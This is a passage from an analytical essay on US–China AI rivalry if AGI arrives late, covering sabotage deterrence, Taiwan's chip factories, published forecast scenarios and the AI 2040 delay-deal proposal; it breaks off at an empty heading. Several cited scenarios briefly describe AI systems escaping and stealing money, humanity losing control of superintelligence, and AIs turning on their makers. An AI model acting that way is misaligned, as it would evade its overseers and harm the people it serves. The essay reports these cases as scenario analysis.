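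Data centres also have to remain vulnerable. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and a buried one would take three to five times as long to build. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one started in 2027 would open between 2033 and 2037. It would not help in a crisis in 2028, but it could matter if AGI came late. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such a project could cost several hundred billion dollars, would be hard to expand, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. The difficulty of expanding may be the most serious of these problems. Even if the largest AI data centres grew at only half their recent pace, a site as large as today's biggest would be a twelfth the size of the largest one six years from now.

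Both sides must recognise what would provoke an attack, which is difficult when the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a dangerous model the next. Longer timelines would help by giving governments time to agree on limits and set up inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might report only whether a site was building a prohibited model. Brundage distinguishes attacking a rival that has merely pulled ahead from enforcing a rule that the rival had accepted and then broken. But a slow takeoff could make the line harder to draw, because if each model were only slightly better than the last, there might never be an obvious moment to object.

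By the mid-2030s, MAIM would probably work less well as an improvised threat and better as a way to enforce an agreement. Its proponents hope the threat of sabotage will push governments towards inspections, and they do not want the standoff to last for decades.

### Criticisms of MAIM

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a peace in which great powers control AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead. One reply is that MAIM describes a danger that already exists, and that managing it is better than ignoring it. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities and a clearly understood ladder of escalation, so that a cyberattack does not lead to a larger war. But they also go beyond describing the danger when they advise states to develop more ways of attacking AI projects.

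China might also not want to sabotage American projects. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. Fearon's view of nuclear weapons gives Beijing a reason to expect otherwise. Mueller adds that China may prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results and put them to use faster. In that case, sabotage would destroy what its spies were trying to copy. Copying makes sense while China is a few months behind and can catch up, but much less sense once a fast takeoff has begun, which is when MAIM's proponents most need the threat of sabotage to be credible.

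Another difficulty is that MAIM treats each country as a single decision-maker. IAPS thinks this is somewhat true of China but less true of the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. A company might continue a training run that the government would have stopped. But IAPS thinks Washington would probably take more control once attacks began, and on a ten-year timeline it might do so earlier.

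In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them. Such an agreement would be hard to keep for ten years, because companies also have to protect their sites from criminals, terrorists and ordinary wars.

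### Taiwan's factories as a target

A preventive war over AI would most easily merge with an older dispute in the case of Taiwan. Beijing claims the island for reasons unrelated to AI, but TSMC, which makes most American AI chips, also has most of its factories there. China could hurt the United States without capturing those factories, by imposing a blockade that stopped exports or the supply of fuel and materials.

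America would keep the chips it had already installed, so the damage would depend on how long the contest lasted after the attack. The table shows how much of its planned stock of compute America would have if only part of its new supply survived, assuming the stock would otherwise double every year.

| New supply that survives | Stock after one year, compared with plan | After three years |
|---|---|---|
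| None | 50% | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 39% |
| 70% | 85% | 74% |

If superintelligence were a few months away, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to stop it. American companies would finish building it with the chips they had, and China would have started a war for little gain. An attack would do the most harm to American AI if it came several years before superintelligence. This weakens one of the assumptions in *AI 2027*, whose Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan in August 2027, four months before superintelligence arrives in the race ending. An attack that late would make more sense as an attempt to gain bargaining power.

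New factories outside Taiwan would reduce the damage, but they take years to build. In 2025 TSMC told investors that about 30% of its capacity for chips of 2 nm and below would be in Arizona once it had completed all its planned plants there. Those plants would make little difference in 2028 but a large one in the mid-2030s, provided they could get their chips packaged and keep running without help from Taiwan.

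As the new plants reduced America's need for Taiwan's chips, the United States would lose less if China took the island, and Beijing might come to doubt that Washington would fight. An attack would then be less useful to China as a way of slowing American AI, but perhaps less risky as a way of gaining Taiwan.

### Taiwan and China's military dates

China's armed forces have official modernisation goals for 2027, 2035 and mid-century. William Burns, then CIA director, said in 2023 that Xi Jinping had told the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but stressed that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. The dates are therefore some evidence of when an invasion might become possible, but little evidence that it will happen.

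Longer timelines affect the incentive to wait. If China's military will be much stronger in 2035, and its leaders see no sudden American breakthrough coming, they have a good reason to be patient. An imminent takeoff would remove that reason and might lead them to attack before they were ready. If AGI arrives late, they would not face this pressure in the 2020s. In the 2030s China would have a better military, and the United States might feel pressure to act quickly instead.

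AI could also change how a war is fought. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American bases in the western Pacific, and that better targeting could help China disable those bases early in an invasion if China got it before the United States did. On balance he expects AGI to favour the defender. Attackers have to cross open ground or water, where drones and accurate missiles can find them, while the defenders' mobile launchers can hide. If both sides got such weapons gradually, an invasion would become harder. A blockade would be less affected, because China could threaten merchant ships with its navy and missiles without landing troops.

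A blockade is also the better of the two options for a long contest. China could lift it in return for concessions, and it would leave the factories standing. But it works slowly, so it is a poor choice for a government that thinks it has only months left.

### An invasion after slow American progress

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a story responding to *AI 2027*, tests the idea that slower progress would reduce the danger. It keeps most of the original scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war causes a depression, OpenBrain cuts back its plans, and the United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. China has only older and smuggled chips, and cannot keep up even with the slowed United States. In late 2026 it invades Taiwan, a year or two earlier than it had planned.

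Washington stays out, partly because the US no longer imports much from Taiwan. TSMC's engineers then destroy their own factory to keep it from China. Both countries start building replacements, but these will take more than four years, and until then neither can add much compute. DeepCent's best model speeds up research only threefold because its copies all think alike. By the end of 2027 progress has nearly stopped, and a treaty looks possible. The story's author calls this scenario semi-plausible and not the most likely future. By early December 2026, neither the depression nor the invasion it describes had happened.

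In the two-period case, slower American progress should have made China more patient, because its position was worsening more slowly. In the story, however, China wants the factories themselves. This is closer to another of Fearon's commitment problems, in which states fight over something that is itself a source of power. His example is the Golan Heights, which give their owner an advantage in any later war. Powell showed that bargaining over such things can fail when a small concession would suddenly make one side much stronger.

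A chip factory differs from a strategic hill because its own engineers can wreck it and it needs a constant supply of foreign parts and materials. The invasion in the story is a miscalculation, and China would have done better to wait for its own industry to grow. Governments do make such mistakes, so the story is a fair warning that slow progress does not guarantee peace. It is weaker evidence that slow progress makes war more likely, because the invasion results largely from a trade war that cuts America's ties with Taiwan.

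The loss of TSMC also hurts both countries in the story, because neither has another source of advanced chips. By the mid-2030s that may no longer be true. If China were making most of its own AI chips while American companies still depended on Taiwan, destroying TSMC's factories would stop American growth and leave China's largely intact. An attack on Taiwan would then be more useful to China than it is now, even if China captured nothing. China would gain much less if the United States had built enough factories elsewhere. The incentive to attack in the 2030s therefore depends partly on which country reduces its dependence on Taiwan first.

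## Published scenarios with slow or late AI

Several writers have imagined how the United States and China would compete if AI advanced slowly or reached the decisive stage only in the 2030s. Most describe years of rivalry over trade, technical standards and AI adoption instead of a sudden crisis. But one of the most detailed scenarios set in the 2030s has a version that ends with a blockade of Taiwan and an American surrender.

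### Eight worlds for American strategy

Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, do not predict when anything will happen. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* article from January, ask three questions with two possible answers each:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged"? Bounded AI reaches limits, at least for a while, and jagged AI is much better at some tasks than others.
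- Can rivals copy breakthroughs quickly, for instance by theft or distillation, or does catching up require chips, data and expertise that are hard to get?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to copy American advances later?

The answers combine into eight worlds.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | What the United States faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
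| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Sole leadership, which other countries may distrust |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread of dangerous AI |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead in which to build defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding innovation race |
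| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead, with time for safety |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Commercial competition like that over 5G |

In World 1, Washington would tighten export controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it could enforce them. In World 5, the controls would still slow China, but officials would have to avoid hindering the spread of American AI abroad. In World 7, they would help less and might do harm, because China could quickly copy American technology anyway. The usefulness of controls does not depend on superintelligence alone, though. In World 3, chip controls would be useless if China had its own good alternative to American chips, but could still slow it if it was catching up by theft or distillation.

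Spending changes more sharply. World 1 might justify a second Manhattan Project, and the government would have to choose between one secure project and several competing laboratories. In World 5 the government would keep investing in research, though not at emergency levels, and build up robotics and manufacturing over the long term. In World 7 it would also finance data centres and networks in other countries through the federal Development Finance Corporation. In World 8 investment would mostly follow expected revenue.

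In World 1, American diplomacy would centre on China, because both countries would want to avoid losing control of superintelligence. They might agree to limit development until safety work caught up, but either could gain by cheating. A deal would be more workable in World 3, where both would fear terrorists and rogue states getting the technology. In World 2, the United States could slow down without a deal. In the bounded worlds, diplomats would focus more on third countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

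Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would turn out in the most dangerous worlds, especially World 1.

If AGI arrives late, no single world describes the whole period. The United States would spend years in a bounded world and then enter one with superintelligence, which makes irreversible policies risky. Publishing a model's weights may be sensible in World 7, but no government could recall them if World 1 followed. Catching up would also become easier for China as its chip industry grew, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

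The bounded worlds also look less likely than they did in January, since METR has found that AI is speeding up its own development.

### When AI levels off

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes two in which AI progress is gradual. In "Plateau", companies run out of good training data, and progress has almost stopped by late 2026. Washington and Beijing continue their trade war, but their officials no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military edge. In one ending, AI becomes an ordinary tool by 2029. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches criminals through an openly published model. The resulting cyberattacks damage relations between the powers, but the United States, China and the European Union still pass matching laws against publishing the largest models.

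In "Big AI", agents can complete projects lasting several hours by the end of 2027 but still need human supervision. Export controls have left Chinese companies more than a year behind. Beijing invests heavily without starting an all-out arms race, because the agents are not militarily decisive. America's worst quarrel is with Europe, where several American AI companies suspend their services in one ending.

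The think tank's other three stories have fast AI. "Arms race" follows the familiar crisis, in which China steals American models in 2027 and invades or blockades Taiwan in 2028. In "Take-off", both countries have superintelligent systems by early 2029 and people gradually lose influence over them. "Diplomacy" begins with an accident in late 2027, when copies of an American AI escape and steal about $140,000. The two governments set up a hotline. In 2029 they agree not to let companies release more capable models to the public, but both countries keep developing such models internally. In one ending, a treaty creates a licensing system in 2031, while in the other, both countries return to competition that year.

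The slow stories have no arms race partly because of how Centre for Future Generations built them. The team started with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. One question was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, and another was whether there was an arms race, in which both governments had launched big projects to win a decisive strategic advantage. The team thought governments would not make AI a top security priority without self-accelerating progress, so it discarded the 128 combinations that had an arms race but not the threefold speedup.

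That guess is reasonable, but governments can also act on what they expect. Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, long before AI had automated much research. The restrictions fell far short of a crash programme, but they show that serious rivalry over AI can begin early.

The think tank finished its research in April 2025, and neither slow scenario matches 2026 well. AI progress sped up instead of levelling off, and Chinese models stayed less than a year behind American ones.

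### When factories and institutions set the pace

The crisis could also disappear if AI kept improving but the physical world changed slowly. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, by the blogger L Rudolf L, AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed after about 2028. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless called the scenario an "extremely slow takeoff". L Rudolf L explained that the AIs still sometimes need expensive experiments, and that raw intelligence no longer limits much else, so people hardly notice further gains. By 2027 scientists give AI almost all their mathematical and theoretical work, but people still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments, and economic growth reaches only 5%.

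The United States competes largely by trying to keep technology from China. It tightens chip controls in 2025, and by 2027 it has refused Anthropic's request to share safety findings with Chinese laboratories. It also tries to restrict tools that can prove a program is free of errors, but open-source developers are only about six months behind. AI-written code makes computer systems easier to defend than to attack, so cyberattacks, which help drive the plot of *AI 2027*, become less effective. After a later power struggle, China's Communist Party promises to preserve a population of at least one billion Han Chinese with the freedom to have children.

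L Rudolf L attributes much of the good outcome to how leaders see themselves. American politicians want to live up to their idea of a free people, and Chinese politicians want their civilisation to continue. The outcome also depends on researchers having learned by 2027 how to train models whose goals developers can still change. One reader objected that L Rudolf L simply declares this problem solved.

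Kokotajlo commented that industry grows too slowly in the scenario. In the story, robotic industry on Mars is on course to cover the planet by 2055. Starting from one square mile, that takes about 26 doublings, or 26 years if the industry doubles annually. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to invent factories that double in a week or less, as grass and algae do. At one doubling a week, the same growth would take about six months.

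The speed of industrial growth also determines how much a lead matters. If industry doubles every year, a six-month head start makes the leader's industry 1.4 times as large as its rival's. If it doubles every week, the same head start makes it about 67 million times as large, unless materials or energy run out first. The long coexistence in *A History of the Future* is believable only if growth stays near the slow end of that range.

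### When the crisis returns in the 2030s

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spent three days on *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which he called his mainline scenario. In the scenario, AI does not fully automate coding until January 2033. Before then, companies compete for users because user data improves their models. By the end of 2032, AI does about half of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, and US unemployment reaches 10%.

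China spends those years catching up in chips and moving ahead in robots. In 2032 it has 200 million robots to America's 40 million. In Dean's story, a shortage of training data holds robotics back until simulated worlds solve the problem in 2028, though he later came to think other data sources were more plausible. *Android Dreams*, a separate scenario about robots, puts the largest dataset of robot actions at less than 0.01% of its leading language model's data.

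The story then splits. In the fast version, an American company's AI invents a far more efficient way to learn, and superintelligence arrives within months. The company spends about two months working out how to make the new system care about people, but that is not enough. The United States wins the race, and humanity later loses control of the AI.

In the slow version, AI improves by learning on the job, so it needs data from widespread use, and superintelligence does not arrive until mid-2035. China pulls ahead in 2034. The United States steps up its sabotage, and China blockades Taiwan, which cuts the flow of new chips to the United States by 40%. China completes its superintelligence with the United States only four months behind. The system builds a missile defence that works even against nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

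Dean expects a fast takeoff to favour the United States, which starts with more compute, and a slow one to favour China, which would then have time to build chips and use its larger numbers of robots and researchers. Both takeoffs start on the same date, so the claim is about speed, but it also depends on what China has built by that date.

In the story, the quality-adjusted output of the Western chip industry is ten times China's in 2025 and twice China's in early 2031. The ratio therefore shrinks by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the parity formula gives:

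ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

That would bring the two level in late 2033, which fits the plot. It also requires China to mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines by early 2031. Dean later placed this date closer to his 30th percentile than to his median, and the AI Futures Project's lithography forecast puts mass production in the late 2030s or later. If the later dates are right, a slow takeoff in 2033 would probably begin while China was still well behind.

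The Chinese lead also depends heavily on prices. In 2034, computing power equal to one H100 costs an American company $2,500 and a Chinese company $500. American companies spend two to three times as much in total, but China still gets 1.7 to 2.5 times as much computing power. Making the chip accounts for only $1,000 of the American price, so a US government that feared defeat would have a strong reason to try to force suppliers to sell at cost. If it succeeded, and factories could meet the demand, the same American spending would buy 1 to 1.5 times as much computing power as China gets.

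The surrender is harder to believe than the chip race. One reader objected, as Fearon does, that a missile shield cannot stop a smuggled bomb. The reader instead expected a standoff in which each country respected the other's sphere of influence, even if China had much more industry.

### A rivalry between near-equals

Yan Xuetong, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects that kind of standoff to develop without a technological crisis first. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Jia, 2026) presents an English version of his forecast. Yan predicts an intense arms race but little risk of direct war. He reasons that a stronger power seeks a quick victory and a weaker one prefers a long struggle, while equals tend to respond in kind and so understand each other better. He notes that American and Soviet leaders had more reason to fear war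 early in the Cold War than after they reached a rough balance.

The competition moves into cyberspace and digital technology. Yan expects the two governments to agree on rules for AI and AGI and then seek support from other countries, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear non-proliferation. Brazil probably adopts Chinese technical standards, and Japan probably adopts American ones. Both militaries reorganise around more intelligent weapons, and American allies become less willing to help contain China.

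Near-equality may well be safer than a large imbalance, but reaching it would take the United States through years of relative decline, when, according to Fearon's theory, the temptation to attack is greatest. Yan also relies on Chinese foreign policy staying consistent while American policy swings every four years. One reader noticed that he discusses future American leaders but not who might lead China in 2035. Yan reviewed his own predictions for the decade to 2023 and judged 82.3% of them correct.

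One of the *Scenarios for 2040* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes a similar future. In it, the United States and China rebuild their trade while competing over technology, political influence and models of government. The risk of a major war is low because both governments have put economic growth first.

### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Pace or date of AI | US–China plot | Assumption that matters most |
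|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman, Worlds 5–8 | No superintelligence for an extended period | Competition to innovate and to spread AI abroad | AI reaches limits |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | Progress stalls in late 2026 | Trade war without an AI arms race | Training data runs short |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Big AI" | Gradual progress to 2028 | China more than a year behind | Chip controls hold |
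| Centre for Future Generations, "Diplomacy" | Fast until 2029, then restricted | Hotline and partial agreement | An accident frightens governments |
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | Fast research, slow effects to 2040 | Long coexistence | Physical growth stays slow |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast version | Superintelligence in 2033 | America wins, then loses control of AI | A much more efficient algorithm |
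| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow version | Superintelligence in 2035 | Sabotage, blockade, American surrender | China overtakes in chips |
| Yan's forecast, in Jia | No date for AGI | Arms race without war | Equal powers deter each other |
| ODNI, "Competitive Coexistence" | No date for AGI | Trade alongside rivalry | Both put growth first |

In the calmer scenarios, the US and China compete mainly for customers and influence in other countries, and their armed forces adopt AI in stages. Neither government thinks the next few months will decide the outcome, so neither has to choose quickly between attacking and giving in.

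The writers disagree about which country gains from the extra time. Export controls keep China behind in "Big AI", Yan expects rough equality, and China overtakes the United States in Dean's slow version. These differences come partly from how long each writer expects China's chip shortage to last. The evidence on chips suggests that China will reach large-scale production in the early to mid-2030s. That would be too late to help China in "Big AI" and might not be enough for the victory Dean describes.

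The scenarios also differ on whether agreements would work. In late 2033 in Dean's story, both governments promise to keep humans in control of military AI, and both secretly break the promise. Yan expects shared rules to develop. The governments in "Diplomacy" restrict public releases, which they can check, but not internal research. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, has the most far-reaching agreement, a ten-year delay.

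### Why late stories are fewer and calmer

Part of the reason is that detailed stories get harder to write as they get longer. If a writer has an 80% chance of getting each year's main events right, a three-year story has a 51% chance of being right throughout, and a ten-year story 11%. Dean advises other writers to project a few current trends forward, work out what AI could do at that point, and repeat until AI has automated coding. Each repetition adds guesses, and the writer has to make up elections, inventions and factories that nobody can yet foresee.

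A scenario's purpose also affects what it includes. At a workshop early in the work on *AI 2027*, the organisers asked participants to write mainly about events that affect when superintelligence arrives, whether humanity loses control, and whether the future is good. A dispute over technical standards would rarely qualify. The Centre for Future Generations left out the possibility that powerful open models do no serious harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policymakers.

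Some urgent stories about China are also sponsored. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. A defence contractor can profit from such fears, which may help explain why these stories spread, but the stories could still be right.

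Writers choose their dates partly on evidence. The workshop's participants were told to set their stories at their own median or most likely date for superintelligence, so people with short timelines wrote stories that cover a shorter period. After the forecasts of November 2026, early dates look better founded than they did a year earlier. But that evidence does not show that a late crisis would be mild. Dean's story is as violent as *AI 2027*, although its crisis comes about six years later.

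The calm in the slowest scenarios is even weaker evidence, because those scenarios are mostly about what AI would do. China and the United States could go to war over Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with AI, and a scenario about AI levelling off could easily leave that war out.

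## AI 2040 and the case for a negotiated delay

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China could use a verified deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If both countries went as fast as they could, it would arrive in 2030. The AI Futures Project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American government makes the choices the project recommends, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when cheating benefits them.

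Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios that the transition to superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. The 2030 date is Larsen's median forecast, but Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August that he expected superintelligence sooner. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner pursues a deal with Beijing.

### What the two governments agree to

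The deal has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.

The governments then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments trace many of the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The owners move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors can enter.

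Licensed sites either serve customers or do research and training. The sites that serve customers have slow connections between chips, which makes them very inefficient for training new models. At the research and training sites, inspectors from several countries watch the work and companies must publish their methods, so outside experts could spot a dangerous technique without waiting for a regulator. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports publishing methods because researchers could learn which ones are frightening and stop using them. Open research would also help companies in other countries catch up. The AI Futures Project wants this because it fears that one company or government could otherwise control all of the most powerful AI.

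Both governments also accept a limit on AI capabilities, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches top human experts and use it to research how to control more powerful systems. So AGI arrives around 2035 in the scenario, and the delay to 2040 applies only to superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox report that even with this delay, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

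### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors would have to check that known data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and that no large unknown ones existed. The monitoring equipment looks affordable. Kokotajlo estimates that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology would probably take one or two years to prepare.

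Friedman is less confident. He points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule, while the scenario allows about three years to go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement. He also doubts that any such system can work without trust, since each country must still trust the inspectors, the monitoring devices and the initial chip count.

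Data centres are easier to inspect than weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) found workable ways to check compliance with some international agreements on AI, but expected severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A deal on data centres could therefore leave military drones largely unregulated. Harack also found that research and policy changes made soon could reduce the cost of verification and the security worries it raises. If AGI arrived late, governments would have more time for this work, but they would have to begin before the danger seemed urgent.

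Chips that inspectors missed could supply a secret project. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimated that it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The project would also struggle to use legally available expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would notice. The scenario gives it less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win.

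A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would benefit even if its secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed America in the meantime. That would tempt a country that is behind. The temptation would be weaker if the two countries were level when they signed, since the deal would then slow both about equally.

### Why the delay has to end

Treaties rarely last as long as their authors hope. Astral Codex Ten cites the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have a 27% chance of lasting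 20 years intact and a 4% chance of lasting 50.

Hidden chips also limit how long the deal can last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then. Better algorithms would gradually make the same chips more dangerous. If researchers could eventually train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's equipment, inspectors would be unable to find every project.

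These limits would be tighter if the deal began later. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and inspectors always missed 1.5% of it, the hidden stock would be 64 times as large for a deal that began in 2035 as for one that began in 2029. Better algorithms would also get more out of each chip. Legal projects would be larger too, but a secret project needs only enough compute to build something dangerous. A deal signed in the mid-2030s might therefore provide a delay of considerably less than ten years.

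### What happens if the deal breaks down

Chips would keep accumulating during the delay, so a race that restarted in 2035 could be much faster than the one the governments had stopped. The AI Futures Project proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each government would have switches that could disable the other's sites. As a cruder safeguard, American companies would build theirs in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could easily seize its rival's data centres, so the owners would presumably wreck them first, leaving only chips from before the deal.

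Friedman objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, when both would have their own demands. He also fears that such vulnerable sites would tempt governments to strike first during a false alarm.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* asks whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

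China would have a further reason to hesitate. Forethought gives these shares of the world's compute:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in 2040 under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Chips from before the deal, kept in storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the new data centres were destroyed, America's advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Punishing an American violation this way would therefore weaken China relative to the United States. An American government that wanted its old advantage back might welcome the agreement's collapse.

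The stored chips preserve the balance of power from the day the deal was signed, so the date matters a lot. If China had roughly as many chips as the United States at signing, the two countries would be roughly level if the deal collapsed. Neither would gain on the other by destroying data centres, and China's threat to punish a violation would be more credible. Forethought also worries that a failed deal would leave China much stronger, but if the deal were signed late, China would already have most of that strength.

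Forethought leans towards a different kind of delay, which would freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved too risky, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres once built.

### Terms that both capitals could accept

In the scenario, China signs because it is losing the race and a tie would be an improvement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) suspect instead that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it expects the United States to obey rules that China intends to ignore. Inspections could address that worry, but they would not persuade American officials who do not want to give up a lead.

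Friedman's objection also centers on that lead. He argues that Beijing would insist on terms that let China catch up, and Washington would refuse them. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that superintelligence threatens its owner in a way that nuclear weapons do not. He thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their makers. He also thinks a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy. On this view, the United States would be giving up a lead it could not safely use.

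The two positions can be compared with a rough calculation. Suppose a race ends either in catastrophe for everyone or in one country taking everything. A deal divides the gains between them, but still carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A. Then the smallest share that a country should accept is:

smallest share = its chance of winning the race × (1 − risk from racing) ÷ (1 − risk under the deal)

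| America's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe from racing | Least America would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 53% | 6% |
| 90% | 25% | 79% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 44% | 44% |

A deal is possible in every row because the two countries' minimum shares add up to less than 100%. The size of that gap depends only on how dangerous racing is, and there would be no gap if racing were no riskier than the deal. China's position in the race changes which deals are possible. Open research pushes the two countries towards a tie, since the follower can copy whatever the leader publishes. The United States would reject an even split in the first two rows, as Friedman expects, but both countries would accept one in the last two.

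Even if the two countries were nearly level, each government might believe it was ahead. If Washington put its chance of winning at 70% and Beijing put its own at 60%, no division would satisfy both unless they thought racing carried at least a 35% risk of catastrophe. Secret projects would make such disagreements more likely.

Each country's willingness to negotiate also depends on which one is gaining. If talks began in the early 2030s while China was catching up in chips, Beijing could expect better terms each year and might stall, while the United States would have reason to settle quickly. In a reply to a critic, the AI Futures Project's Kokotajlo accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal once it had caught up, but said that the United States would have more, because the side falling behind usually wants a deal more. Since a deal needs both countries' agreement, talks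 would probably go best once the two were level and both expected to stay that way, or when both believed that a takeoff was about to begin.

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, shows how a country that is behind may respond to a proposed agreement. An international authority would have controlled nuclear technology, but the United States would have kept its bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working, and that the United States and China are further from a cold war today than the superpowers were then. But a government that expects to catch up soon has less reason to accept inspections while it is behind.

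The United States would also have less to offer in the 2030s. Friedman suggests relaxing export controls in return for Chinese concessions, but that offer would be worth much less to China once it made enough chips of its own. Counting chips would become harder too. Nvidia and TSMC would hold many of the records in 2029, but by the mid-2030s American inspectors would depend more on records held by Huawei and SMIC.

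Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends developing verification technology and lengthening the American lead, to gain time and bargaining power. These aims partly conflict. A longer lead could get the United States better terms, but Washington would also expect a larger share and so be less willing to accept the tie that open research tends to produce.

### Whether the governments could carry it out

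Friedman also argues that the plan assumes each government has the other's strengths. An American president would have to reorganise private companies and data centres as quickly as China's government could, despite Congress, the courts and the states. The Communist Party would have to tolerate independent auditors and honestly disclose work linked to the military. More time would not obviously make the Party more open, because it controls information by choice rather than from a temporary lack of expertise. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled themselves.

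He recommends starting smaller, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited inspections of civilian sites. There has been some movement towards talks, though it falls far short of the two countries opening data centres to each other's inspectors. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, reported that the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill in spring 2026, and cited a report that both governments were considering AI as a topic for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

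Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that the scenario should have included serious American regulation before the deal, partly because China would be more likely to agree to rules that the United States already followed. He told Rodriguez and Cox that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. Slowing American companies would have much less effect on a China that had reached the frontier by itself.

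American voters might object to the monitoring even without China's involvement. Several critics called the plan a "global panopticon", a charge that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects. Kokotajlo replied to one critic that the plan would still work reasonably well if far more of users' conversations with AI were private.

### A deal with no way to settle disputes

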